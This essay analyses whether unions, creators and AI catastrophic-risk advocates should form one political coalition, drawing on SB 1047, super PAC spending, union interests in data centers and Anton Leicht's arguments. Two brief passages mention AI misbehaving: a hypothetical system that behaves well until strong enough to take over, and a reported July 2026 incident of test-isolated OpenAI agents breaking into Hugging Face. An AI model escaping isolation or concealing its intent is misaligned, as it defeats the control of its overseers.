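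Another creators' bill, AB 2013, was also awaiting Governor Newsom's signature. It would require AI developers to disclose information about their training data, including whether it contained copyrighted work. A joint letter of September 19 asked Newsom to sign it together with SB 1047. NAVA (2024), the American voice actors' association, published the letter on its website. The letter is the clearest case of the two causes sharing one request, since it combined creators' demand to know what models were trained on with catastrophic-risk advocates' demand to limit the harm models could do.

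Newsom accepted half of the request.

| California bill, 2024 | What it required | Known backers among unions and creators | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2602 | Specific terms, and a lawyer or union, before a contract can replace a performer with a replica | SAG-AFTRA | Signed |
| AB 1836 | Consent from a dead performer's estate | SAG-AFTRA | Signed |
| AB 2013 | Disclosure about training data | Concept Art Association | Signed |
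| SB 1047 | Safeguards against catastrophe from the costliest models | SAG-AFTRA, SEIU, the state labor federation and others | Vetoed |

He had hinted at the veto two weeks earlier at a technology conference, where he worried about a "chilling effect," particularly on open-source developers, and about California losing its dominance in AI. He also asked which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and said, "I can't solve for everything."

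In his September 29 veto message, Newsom accepted that the threats were real but denied that SB 1047 was the best way to protect people from them. He objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, a feature Bennett had praised, because a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous and the public might feel safer than it was. He also complained that the bill did not account for whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting.

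According to The Verge's anonymous source, some of the celebrities felt even before the veto that Newsom had "played them" by signing the replica bills with great fanfare so that people would think he had dealt with AI. Others still expected him to do the right thing. There is no way to know what Newsom intended, but even without a plan, he could please the performers, refuse the catastrophic-risk advocates and stay on good terms with Hollywood, because each bill helped one group. A month later, he was at a Los Angeles studio with Crabtree-Ireland, announcing a larger tax credit for film production.

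A stronger alliance might have tried to prevent this by making its support for one bill depend on another. SAG-AFTRA does not seem to have considered that, probably because its members had struck for the replica bills, and delaying those bills to help SB 1047 would have been very hard to explain.

### The laws that followed

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he promised to consult experts and return to the issue. In September 2025 he signed a successor, SB 53, also by Wiener. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which also bind frontier developers, came afterward.

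Unions' and creators' positions on SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 are much less certain than their positions on SB 1047. A coalition of advocacy groups urged Newsom to sign SB 53, including Tech Oversight California, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and the Center for Digital Democracy, according to StateScoop. None of these three is a union or a creators' body, but the coalition had other members, and unions may have been among them. It is not yet established whether SEIU, SAG-AFTRA or any other union supported, opposed or ignored any of the three laws, so it is unclear whether the 2024 coalition continued or fell apart.

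Unions and creators also lobbied state legislatures on other issues. Politico's *Hollywood's AI copyright frustrations boil over* describes California's entertainment workers pressing for copyright legislation after a disappointing year. Danny Lin, president of the Animation Guild, told legislators that Los Angeles was "bleeding out in front of my very eyes." The AFL-CIO had set up a task force to fight for "commonsense, strong AI safety policy" in states and cities. The federation announced it as part of a program on AI at work, so the phrase may refer to workplace protections, such as limits on automated firing, rather than frontier safety rules.

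In 2024 unions publicly supported the safety advocates' bill. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocates' group, in turn joined a letter on workers and AI led by the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and three other organizations, according to the Economic Policy Institute.

### OpenAI's restructuring and Britain's copyright fight

In 2025 labor groups and catastrophic-risk advocates both tried to stop OpenAI from removing its business from its nonprofit parent's control. In April a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups petitioned the state's attorney general, mainly to protect assets they said belonged to the public. Later that month former OpenAI employees, with Hinton and other researchers, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan so that the nonprofit could put safety above profit.

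These appeals had separate organizers but pressured the same official for compatible reasons. They don't by themselves show a joint campaign. OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control, and the two attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring in October. Neither group got everything it wanted, and it's impossible to say which appeal mattered more.

British creators fought a bigger campaign that year, against a government proposal to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. In February more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, released an album of near-silent recordings in protest. In the House of Lords, the film director Beeban Kidron repeatedly won votes to make developers disclose which works they had used, but the government used its Commons majority to pass its data bill in June without that requirement.

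The musicians demanded that AI companies get permission and pay to use their work. They did not ask for a frontier safety law, which Labour had promised in 2024. Kate Bush signed the call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025, but she signed on her own behalf, four months after Parliament passed the bill she had protested against.

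## The case for one coalition

Most of this cooperation lasted no longer than a single letter or bill. Some organizers want a permanent coalition, and they broadly agree that catastrophic-risk advocates can't overcome the AI industry's money by persuasion alone, so they need allies with members and votes. Unions and creators have both, and they face the same few companies. The organizers also argue that people organize around harms they already feel, so a coalition should start with jobs and surveillance, then move on to extinction risk.

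### Persuasion against money

Alex McCoy, a progressive organizer who led the left wing of the campaign group Humans First, argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that persuasion will never give AI safety as much power as the industry gets from its money and political influence. He says Congress will legislate on AI either way, and the organized groups that take part will shape the law. John Sherman, who worked in television for decades and now runs the AI Risk Network, says advocates who refuse to broaden their appeal are "not getting anywhere."

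The industry does have a lot of money. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and it claims to have raised more than $140 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts political giving by AI companies and their leaders at over $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterms.

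But that total includes Anthropic, which gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stricter rules. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). By early November, super PACs that favor regulation had outspent the industry's by $44.4 million to $27.9 million (Gage, *The AI factions*, 2026). McCoy's first premise is therefore wrong as a claim about election spending in 2026.

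He could fairly reply that much of this money came from an AI company. In November, themayadecline (2026), a senior adviser to the union-backed super PAC Guardrails Alliance, told catastrophic-risk advocates in *I was Zohran's campaign manager* not to expect OpenAI or Anthropic to be an ally once "substantial checks on their power" are under discussion. Anthropic may well fund the election of candidates who support audits and incident reports, but it would have much less reason to fund a push for a ban on superintelligence. So advocates who want modest frontier safety rules may manage with rich donors, but those who want a ban probably need other backers.

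### Members, votes and strikes

McCoy wants to start with the people AI has already hurt because they are "the people that are going to fight the hardest." Catastrophic-risk advocates have struggled to draw large crowds. Transformer reported that a march on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most. Unions have millions of members, and their leaders already judge candidates on AI. "You're either with workers or you're with millionaires," Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO said in Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Creators can offer fewer votes than unions, but they reach much larger audiences.

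Some of the most insular advocates now seem to accept part of this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years treating public persuasion as a distraction, but in February 2026 they met with Senator Bernie Sanders at the institute's offices.

SB 1047 is the best test of the premise so far, and it provides little support for McCoy's argument, because support from unions and actors didn't prevent the veto. Their campaign may have made SB 53 more likely a year later, but nobody has shown that it did.

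The power to strike is also less useful against AI companies than against studios. When actors stop work, studios can't film, but an AI company can go on training its next model. A frontier developer would be hurt if its own researchers and engineers stopped work, and tech workers have recently shown that they have some influence. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after tech workers put pressure on him. That is a real concession, but a much smaller one than stopping a training run.

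### The same few companies

On his website, McCoy sums up his politics as "bottom versus top." He told Transformer that job loss, surveillance and data centers all stem from "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives who have no guardrails." He thinks catastrophic-risk advocates have been trying to address this underlying problem all along.

Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, called the pro-human movement "an immune response" to the race to replace humans, according to Hardin. He first discussed products that had already harmed children, then warned of worse to come. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which he co-founded, argues that no single organization can change the course of AI development, so it also tries to create demand for safer products and bring together countries other than the United States and China.

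The most precise version of the argument comes from themayadecline, the Guardrails adviser, who argues that any rule that meaningfully reduces the risk of extinction will also reduce AI companies' profits. So will rules that keep chatbots out of schools or make the companies compensate displaced workers. The companies will therefore resist all of these rules, and anything that weakens the companies politically helps everyone who wants any of them.

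This shows that the groups share an opponent, but not necessarily a goal. A company that faces several demands can grant the easiest ones and resist the rest. The groups may also disagree about what is wrong. According to Gage, the Guardrails Alliance and its allies believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. But if nobody can control superintelligence, as catastrophic-risk advocates fear, transferring it from billionaires to a government wouldn't help.

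Unions don't always regard AI companies as opponents. In September 2026, AI companies and unions formed a joint group on data centers that aims to develop standards with governments, according to *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026).

### Harms people already feel

McCoy thinks the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, because people feel these issues now. "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," he said, referring to the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

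Sherman is mainly worried about extinction, but he says advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination." He wants them to seek out parents worried about their children and neighbors fighting a data center. He would rather recruit ordinary people to talk to their own communities than send in experts, whom he compares to "strangers from a foreign land." His immediate aim is to make unsafe AI bad for business.

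The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement but parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

People do act on local harms. In November 2026, voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states, according to Gage, and no campaign about extinction has had a comparable result. But a vote against a data center may only move it to another county. We also can't tell from these votes whether Sherman's indirect route would lead to action on extinction risk. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a popular movement would drop that issue.

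### From layoffs to an international ban

Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, philosophers at the University of Oslo, have a much more radical plan for an alliance with labor. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, they propose using anger over automation to win an enforceable international ban on frontier AI research. The ban could be permanent or a moratorium that gives researchers time to make AI safe.

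One case for a single coalition starts from an argument by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that preventing small AI accidents might make a catastrophe more likely, because the public won't support a ban until it sees some harm. On this argument, it might be better to let accidents happen and campaign on them.

Sterri and Skjelbred reject that strategy, partly because they doubt it is permissible to raise the risk of serious harm for a benefit that might never come. They also doubt it would work. A company could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a huge one might come too late for anyone to respond. A dangerous system might also behave well until it was strong enough to take over, and so give no warning. They think mass layoffs are more likely than a useful accident and harder to explain away.

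Their own plan depends on five things:

1. AI replaces workers, or makes them expect to be replaced, quickly and in many industries and countries.
2. Workers see this as a shock that has hit them all, and don't blame themselves for failing to retrain.
3. Organizers turn the anger into a demand to restrict AI development, with support from unions and from small businesses that also stand to lose.
4. Labor movements coordinate across borders and make governments sign and enforce a ban.
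5. All of this happens before anyone builds an AI capable of causing human extinction.

The ban would freeze AI at a level that no longer threatens jobs, and protect humanity from extinction as a side effect.

Speed matters in this plan because slow automation gives workers time to find other jobs and governments time to calm them with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion." They therefore suggest that, in the short run, advocates might support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as labor protections, taxes on AI and a universal basic income.

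They admit that this is at least ethically dubious, but argue that society generally lets firms replace workers with machines because automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run. They also admit that rapid unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, raise the risk of war or leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. But they don't think slowing automation would be safer. A coalition is hard to build before workers can see the threat, and if governments banned only the use of AI, investors could keep funding research until the ban collapsed and powerful systems arrived all at once.

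The third step looks weakest. Laid-off workers could demand severance pay, public jobs or a ban on AI in their own industry, and a government could grant any of these far more easily than it could negotiate a treaty. American unions already ask for retraining and income support, the kind of help that Sterri and Skjelbred would have advocates oppose for a time. A union could learn this from the paper and would then have good reason to leave the coalition. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that some advocates would have to speed up automation while others befriended the unions, and they leave open whether anyone could keep this arrangement from becoming public and defeating itself.

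The fourth step would be difficult for labor movements in the countries that matter most. China allows only one union federation, which the Communist Party controls, so Chinese workers would struggle to force their government to sign anything. Sterri and Skjelbred also don't explain how governments would check that others were complying.

To the fifth, they reply that investors want profits, so companies have to keep selling products and automation should spread before models become deadly. That is plausible, but a developer can also use a new model for its own research before selling it, and if that model is the dangerous one, the danger will come before the layoffs.

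McCoy and Sherman's argument works at least as well, and probably better, if advocates help displaced workers, because unions would then have some reason to trust the advocates.

### Humans First

The Center for AI Safety has tried to build a popular coalition of its own. In January 2026 its managing director, Oliver Zhang, and a colleague incorporated the organization that became Humans First, and the center gave it a start-up loan. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Humans First opened to the public in March as a nonpartisan group. McCoy ran its left half, and Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organize the rally before the January 6 attack on the Capitol, ran its right half.

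This arrangement lasted about a month. In April, Humans First became a purely conservative group chaired by Kremer. She said that official ties to the other side make it hard for a movement's members to trust its leaders, as they must. Critics on the right had also been calling the group a front for effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of the funding for AI safety. On the left, Spitfire News questioned a Humans First organizer's praise for the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. McCoy said at a town hall that the work had given him "weird bedfellows." He helped found Irreplaceable, a successor group for the left, but has since moved on.

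Kremer told Transformer in the summer that Humans First had not yet repaid the loan, and she wouldn't disclose its size. The group didn't answer a question about other donors. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also funded the Center for AI Safety.) No union or creators' body is known to have founded or funded Humans First, so the group has mostly brought together catastrophic-risk advocates and conservative activists.

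Humans First's protests are a small test of Sherman's idea that other concerns can lead people to worry about superintelligence. In July, the group co-hosted a protest against a data center in Kenilworth, New Jersey, which drew more than 30 people in smoke and heavy rain. Those who spoke to Transformer shared the goal of stopping data centers and knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Some may come to worry about superintelligence later, but so far the group has lent its name to their cause and hasn't clearly persuaded them to join its own.

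### The Guardrails Alliance

The Guardrails Alliance has the union money that Humans First lacks. Two progressive organizers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched it in June 2026. *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* (Wimbish, 2026) lists its backers as the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors, the Working Families Party, two other progressive groups, and individuals including current and former tech workers. No creators' organization is on the list. The teachers' federation is therefore paying to defeat the industry's candidates while running a training program with OpenAI and Anthropic.

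The alliance started with about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million. Thomas said it wasn't trying to match the industry "dollar for dollar," according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). The alliance first spent $250,000 on ads for Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, in a congressional primary where Leading the Future spent more than $7 million against him. The ads accused AI billionaires of trying to buy the seat.

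Guardrails Alliance's *Who we are* describes a "big tent" of union members worried about their jobs, parents, AI safety researchers and progressives. The coalition is noticeably narrower on the right. Thomas spoke of stopping an "autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector," Blavity reported, about three months after SAG-AFTRA praised that administration's AI framework.

In October 2026 the alliance's lobbying arm, Guardrails Action, sent candidates a list of demands and warned that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). In a coalition like this, "safety" can include many different concerns. More than two dozen Democratic candidates and representatives supported the Working Families Party's AI proposals for the midterms, according to Mother Jones'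 *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026). Those proposals were about job loss, so a candidate could satisfy the party without taking any position on frontier AI.

The same day, the alliance announced it would spend $1.2 million against three House candidates backed by Leading the Future: Republicans Aaron Flint and Jay Feely, and California Democrat Jimmy Gomez. It later opposed two more Republicans. All five lost, but Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night, so most of these Republicans might have lost anyway. Public First's results also suggest that party mattered more than AI money, since the Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans it backed lost.

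Gomez's loss to a democratic socialist is the interesting case because a Democratic wave can't explain it. But one race in a very liberal district is weak evidence, and voters had many reasons to support his opponent besides her views on AI. The alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic." If it succeeds, candidates will have a reason to refuse the industry's donations, but they will still have to decide whether to vote for a frontier safety bill.

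## The case for keeping catastrophic-risk advocacy separate

Some people who take catastrophic risk seriously think a broad coalition would make that risk harder to reduce. The best known is Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. His *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) advises AI safety donors to dissociate themselves from attempts to build a popular movement.

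Leicht doesn't object to unions or creators campaigning on AI. He wants more small groups that each represent one constituency, and suggests work and artists' copyright as possible subjects. His model is Encode, which used its standing as a youth group to campaign for a law against sexual images of children. Such groups could still help one another on particular bills. He opposes a single movement, started by AI safety groups, that takes in everyone who dislikes AI. He thinks experts would lose credibility and the movement would soon stop working on catastrophic risk.

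### The least popular demand goes first

An organizer who wants a mass movement for regulating AI has to recruit people worried about jobs, inequality or the environment, because most public support for regulation doesn't come from fear of losing control of AI. Leicht expects those concerns to dominate the movement, because they are easier to explain and appeal more to politicians. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, according to Transformer. Leaders who had to give up one demand to keep the others would probably give up the one about extinction.

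Many supporters of a coalition accept the premise. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking to people directly about existential risk won't build the movement AI policy needs. But it concludes that advocates should campaign on more concrete harms, the step that worries Leicht.

He also thinks the goals of AI safety make it unusually hard to keep a movement on course. Members commit to specific demands and may see any change as betrayal, yet the useful demands in AI safety keep changing with the technology. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would have an unworkable demand today. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count road deaths. Since nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, members of an AI safety movement would judge their leaders by visible victories, such as a canceled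 data center.

Leicht's example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives around one policy and then struggled to move them to another. The example is less convincing now that Nigel Farage, who led much of the campaign, has rebuilt a large part of its support around immigration. This suggests that a movement can change its demands if the grievance stays the same. In a broad AI coalition, though, that grievance would probably be resentment of technology companies, and people could go on resenting them without any interest in superintelligence.

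ControlAI, which campaigns only on superintelligence, reaches a similar conclusion. Unlike Leicht, who distrusts mass movements, it wants public support, but it distrusts mixed messages. A reader commenting on Transformer's article on the subject gave a third reason, that voters would come to see AI safety as one more left-wing cause. He argued that a purely left-wing movement would not sway a right-wing administration.

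### Popular measures and safety

Even a successful coalition might win the wrong laws for reducing catastrophic risk. In the 2026 ChinaTalk interview *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht considers what voters would want if unemployment reached 10 percent. He thinks they would mostly be alarmed that AI was suddenly everywhere and would ask the government to stop companies from using it. They would have less reason to care how fast laboratories were developing new models.

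A law against replacing workers with AI agents could satisfy those voters while developers kept training models. They could then use more of their computing power internally to build better ones. Leicht argues that this might increase the danger, because the worst scenarios involve models that are still inside a company. Someone might steal a model, or its developer might lose control of it. He cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

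This is a good argument against assuming that any restriction on AI makes people safer. But Leicht also says in the interview that a pause meant to protect jobs would most likely crash investment in AI. If he is right, developers would struggle to pay for the internal work he fears. Whether such a law would help or hurt depends on how much of developers' research funding comes from customers and from investors who expect more customers.

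Some popular measures would also affect AI development directly. Leicht accepts that advocates could probably win broad support for making data centers harder to build. He objects that companies might build them elsewhere and that China might use the time to catch up in chipmaking, but these objections would apply regardless of who belonged to the coalition.

State legislators have not yet taken drastic action on AI and jobs. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, which draws on a collection of state AI bills from the previous three years, found that the labor bills were modest and narrowly drafted. That is some comfort, but legislators wrote those bills when unemployment was nowhere near 10 percent.

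### Competition for lawmakers' time

Leicht expects job loss to crowd out other AI issues in any case. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, written in early 2025, he points out that voters notice layoffs, care about them and have for generations heard politicians promise jobs. When executives at the White House launch of Stargate, a $500 billion data center project, predicted drastic changes from AI, reporters repeatedly asked about employment.

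Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Very few become law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act did in May 2025. It bans publishing sexual images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). It was a narrow bill about a present harm, and it put no safety duties on frontier developers.

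If Congress passes one large AI law in a session, catastrophic-risk advocates may have to wait years for another chance. Party leaders could tell voters they had dealt with AI, much as Governor Newsom could after he signed the actors' bills in 2024.

But lawmakers spend more time on a subject when voters and donors care about it, and a large jobs bill might be the only bill to which anyone could attach testing rules. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht himself warns that AI policy groups with nothing useful to offer on employment could be left out of the biggest debate in their field, and he suggests policies they could pitch to organized labor. His warning is a reason for these groups to work on jobs, but they could do so without a permanent coalition.

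### A bargain that leaves testing behind

Partners in an alliance may settle separately. Suppose a union and a catastrophic-risk group support a bill that pays for retraining and requires developers to test frontier models. The AI companies would accept the retraining money but fight the testing rules. A senator tells the union that the bill has a 30 percent chance of passing as written and a 60 percent chance without the testing rules.

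Suppose the union values the retraining money at 10 points and the testing rules at 2. Its expected gain from holding out for the whole bill is 0.3 × 12, or 3.6 points. Its expected gain from the smaller bill is 0.6 × 10, or 6 points. The union should take the smaller bill, even though it sincerely wants testing. It would have reason to refuse only if it valued the testing rules at more than 10 points, more than the money for its own members.

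Whether the union should settle depends on how much opposition the testing rules attract. If removing them raised the odds only from 50 to 55 percent, the same union would do better by holding out, which would give it 6 points instead of 5.5. A union is therefore most likely to give up the rules that companies most want to avoid, and these may be the ones that catastrophic-risk advocates value most.

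That doesn't prove the advocates should campaign alone. Suppose a separate testing bill would have a 10 percent chance of passing. If the advocates could still try that bill after the union settled, they would lose nothing by starting with the joint one. Leicht's case is stronger if a settlement would also ruin the separate bill's chances, for example because Congress had passed the retraining money and moved on. Even then, if the joint bill had a 30 percent chance of passing with the union's support, it would be the better choice as long as the union was more than one-third likely to hold out.

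The closest real bill is the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced on September 24, 2026. It would create an AI Horizon Fund for workers, paid for by taxes on digital advertising, AI use and AI companies' "excess profits." According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), the Treasury would lend the fund $30 billion to start. Unemployment benefits would rise to at least 75 percent of lost wages for 26 weeks, and grants would pay for service jobs that lead to careers that rely on human judgment or physical presence. None of the provisions Roll Call describes would require a developer to test a model.

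Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes endorsements of the bill from the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, and from Arizona locals of the Teamsters and the food and commercial workers. Randi Weingarten, the teachers' president, began by calling innovation and safety "two sides of the same coin," then praised the fund for helping workers and communities through the transition. None of the four union leaders asked for rules on frontier models.

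Kelly had used the risk of extinction to introduce the bill. Two days earlier, he told the Senate that people in the industry were discussing the chance that AI "will kill us all by the end of the decade," according to Blog for Arizona's *In a Senate Floor Speech, Arizona Senator Mark Kelly Calls for a* (2026). Kelly, a former space shuttle pilot, said that nobody should answer a flashing master alarm by forming a committee. He then proposed training workers and supporting those whose jobs had disappeared. This is very close to what Leicht fears, because the speech used the risk of extinction to add urgency to a bill about work.

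There is no sign that Kelly or the unions traded away a testing requirement, so it would be unfair to call this a betrayal. Kelly's broader AI plan also raises questions of safety, and Weingarten had said that month that AI safety must be the priority. The unions hadn't won anything yet either, since the bill had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it. But the bill does show that unions can get their main demand into a bill without help from catastrophic-risk advocates.

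When Kelly first released his plan in 2025, the Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* suggested that it might be part of a wider shift among Democrats, from regulating how companies develop models to taxing the companies and spending the money on workers and infrastructure. The libertarian think tank admitted that there was too little detail to tell.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would go further, making large AI companies give the government half their stock and using the returns to fund taxpayer dividends and social programs. It had no co-sponsors either. Leicht opposes government stakes in AI developers because officials would then want those companies to make as much money as possible. Kelly's fund could have the same problem in a milder form, since a union whose members depend on taxes from AI profits has some reason to want the profits to continue. But Sanders's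 plan includes voting shares, which a government could in principle use to slow a company down.

### The reply that Congress will act anyway

McCoy also answered Leicht with his point that Congress will legislate regardless and will listen to whoever is organized. He called Leicht's view an example of the AI safety community's "anti-politics."

Events in the autumn of 2026 support the first part. On September 13, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said lawmakers must act urgently on AI (ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026)). Three days later, two House Democrats announced a bipartisan push for immediate action (Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)). But President Trump was dismissing fears about AI as a hoax, according to Kelly's speech. Democrats' gains in the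 midterms won't remove his veto. Leicht largely agrees with McCoy about the timing. He told ChinaTalk that members of both parties would enter 2027 believing they had to do something.

But catastrophic-risk advocates can organize without joining a coalition. ControlAI lobbies on its own, and Public First Action became a major election spender without becoming a labor group. McCoy shows in his reply that advocates need political power, but he has not yet shown that unions and creators would use theirs to support frontier safety rules.

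Transformer has a better reply: extinction is already at the bottom of the public's concerns and may need other causes to get it onto the agenda at all. Leicht can answer that officials have different priorities. He says the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model frightened senior members of the Trump administration, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, into getting closely involved in AI policy. The administration had publicly committed to leaving AI alone, but it then intervened without needing a popular movement to push it.

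But Leicht thinks the executive order that came from that success focuses too much on hacking. Officials can evidently fixate on the latest scare as easily as the public can, which is the kind of flaw he expects from popular politics. Giving defenders early access to a model lets them repair software before attackers can use it, but it would do much less against a model that designs pathogens, because nobody can stockpile vaccines for all of them in advance.

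Leicht also concedes in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that quiet expert advocacy is unlikely to win expensive measures, such as a slowdown in development or a large international institution. His advice therefore suits people who want audits and incident reports much better than people who want a ban. Those who want a ban need public support, so they have to choose between ControlAI's single message and McCoy's broad one.

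Staying separate also works only if nearly all safety groups do it. Leicht pointed out that once a few take sides, opponents can treat the whole field as partisan. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety have already helped build coalitions, so the field as a whole can no longer stay separate.

### What would prove either side wrong

The next Congress could test Leicht's prediction about settlement, though another joint letter would be weak evidence. The prediction would look wrong if unions refused a serious offer of retraining money because the bill left out testing rules. It would also look wrong if they won that money and then spent lobbyists' time and election funds on a frontier safety bill that did nothing for their members.

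McCoy's side would have to reconsider if unions accepted a bill like Kelly's without protesting the loss of the testing rules. One case might only reflect a bad year in the Senate, but two or three would be hard to explain that way. His argument would also be weaker if small expert groups won binding federal rules without the involvement of unions and creators.

Some states may already have passed safety laws without union help. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier safety rules since the veto of SB 1047, but the unions' role is still unclear. The three cases would support Leicht's argument if lobbying records and legislators' accounts show that unions stayed away, and McCoy's if they show that unions supplied decisive votes.

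## Why many unions and creators keep their distance

Leicht wants catastrophic-risk advocates to stay out of a broad coalition, but many unions and creators have shown little interest in joining one anyway. Some earn money from the growth of AI or hope to bargain for a share of that money. Others suspect that talk of extinction helps AI companies and hurts the people AI already harms. Financial interest explains more of what unions have done in Congress than this suspicion does, and advocates are less able to change it.

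### What data centers are worth to the building trades

A construction worker with a high hourly wage can still have a bad year, because the pay stops when the project ends. There has been less to build outside data centers. Mills Rodrigo reports that other private nonresidential construction spending was nearly 8 percent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. Spending on data centers reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction. Data center spending totaled more than $133 billion over two years.

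In Northern Virginia, this work has given members of Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers far more hours and let the local take on hundreds of new apprentices. An electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts about five years, so the local now needs construction to continue into the 2030s. A pause of even two or three years would leave many of those apprentices without work.

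The building trades have also made formal agreements with the industry. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced its training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026. In April it announced a labor agreement for building a Stargate data center campus in Michigan for OpenAI and Oracle. Such agreements typically settle pay and conditions before work starts, and the unions usually promise in return not to strike.

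That promise matters because electricians, unlike actors and teachers, can keep a developer from using a data center by refusing to wire it. If the Michigan agreement follows the usual pattern, the workers best placed to slow frontier AI by stopping work have agreed not to do so at one of its largest sites.

Unions whose members work in offices see data centers differently from unions whose members build them. In August, Don Slaiman, Local 26's political coordinator, argued in the New York Times that people who enjoy streaming films and banking online should support the data centers behind them. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, answered in the Guardian that labor must unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible. Both men were representing their members sensibly, since an electrician gets paid to work on a data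 center this year, while an office worker may lose a job some years later to the software it runs.

The AFL-CIO, which has to speak for both kinds of union, has been reluctant to side with the seven in ten Americans who oppose an AI data center in their area. That opposition did well in November's local ballots, but Mills Rodrigo argues that labor can't use it unless the unions agree or the federation overrules some of its most powerful members. Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* reported in October that building trades unions and businesses were jointly promoting "common-sense" regulation of data centers, which would presumably still give the unions data centers to build.

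How much this matters to catastrophic-risk advocates depends on what they propose. The Iron Workers supported SB 1047, and a law on audits or incident reports wouldn't take work from them either. But limiting the supply of computing power to slow AI would cost electricians and pipefitters their wages.

### Bargaining over AI

The American Federation of Teachers takes money from AI companies. In July 2025, the federation and its New York City local announced a National Academy for AI Instruction to train schoolteachers in using AI. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are funding it, and Wilkins's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs* puts their contribution at $23 million. The federation said at the launch that it hoped to reach 400,000 educators over five years, so the contribution would come to less than $60 per educator.

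This isn't a lot of money for a union with about 1.8 million members, and it doesn't seem to have stopped the union from opposing the industry. Since the academy's launch, the federation has helped write the Pro-Human AI Declaration and has funded a super PAC that opposes the industry's candidates. The money more likely affects what the union thinks is realistic. An organization that teaches its members to use chatbots at work has already decided that chatbots will be in schools, and it has a reason to ask for better ones.

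Other unions have made much the same decision without a grant. In December 2023, the AFL-CIO and Microsoft announced a partnership under which the company would discuss AI trends with labor leaders and consider workers' views when developing the technology. Microsoft also extended its promise to stay neutral when workers try to unionize. Teamsters president Sean O'Brien wants the federal government to require a safety driver in every robotaxi, according to Axios. That rule would save the driver's job and let the company keep improving the car.

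Bargaining suits unions because the law equips them to do it. A union can win terms from an employer that wants to use AI, as the actors did in 2023, and its officers can show members the result before the next union election. If the government stops the technology, the union has no terms to win. Members may still be better off, but they will have no particular reason to credit the union.

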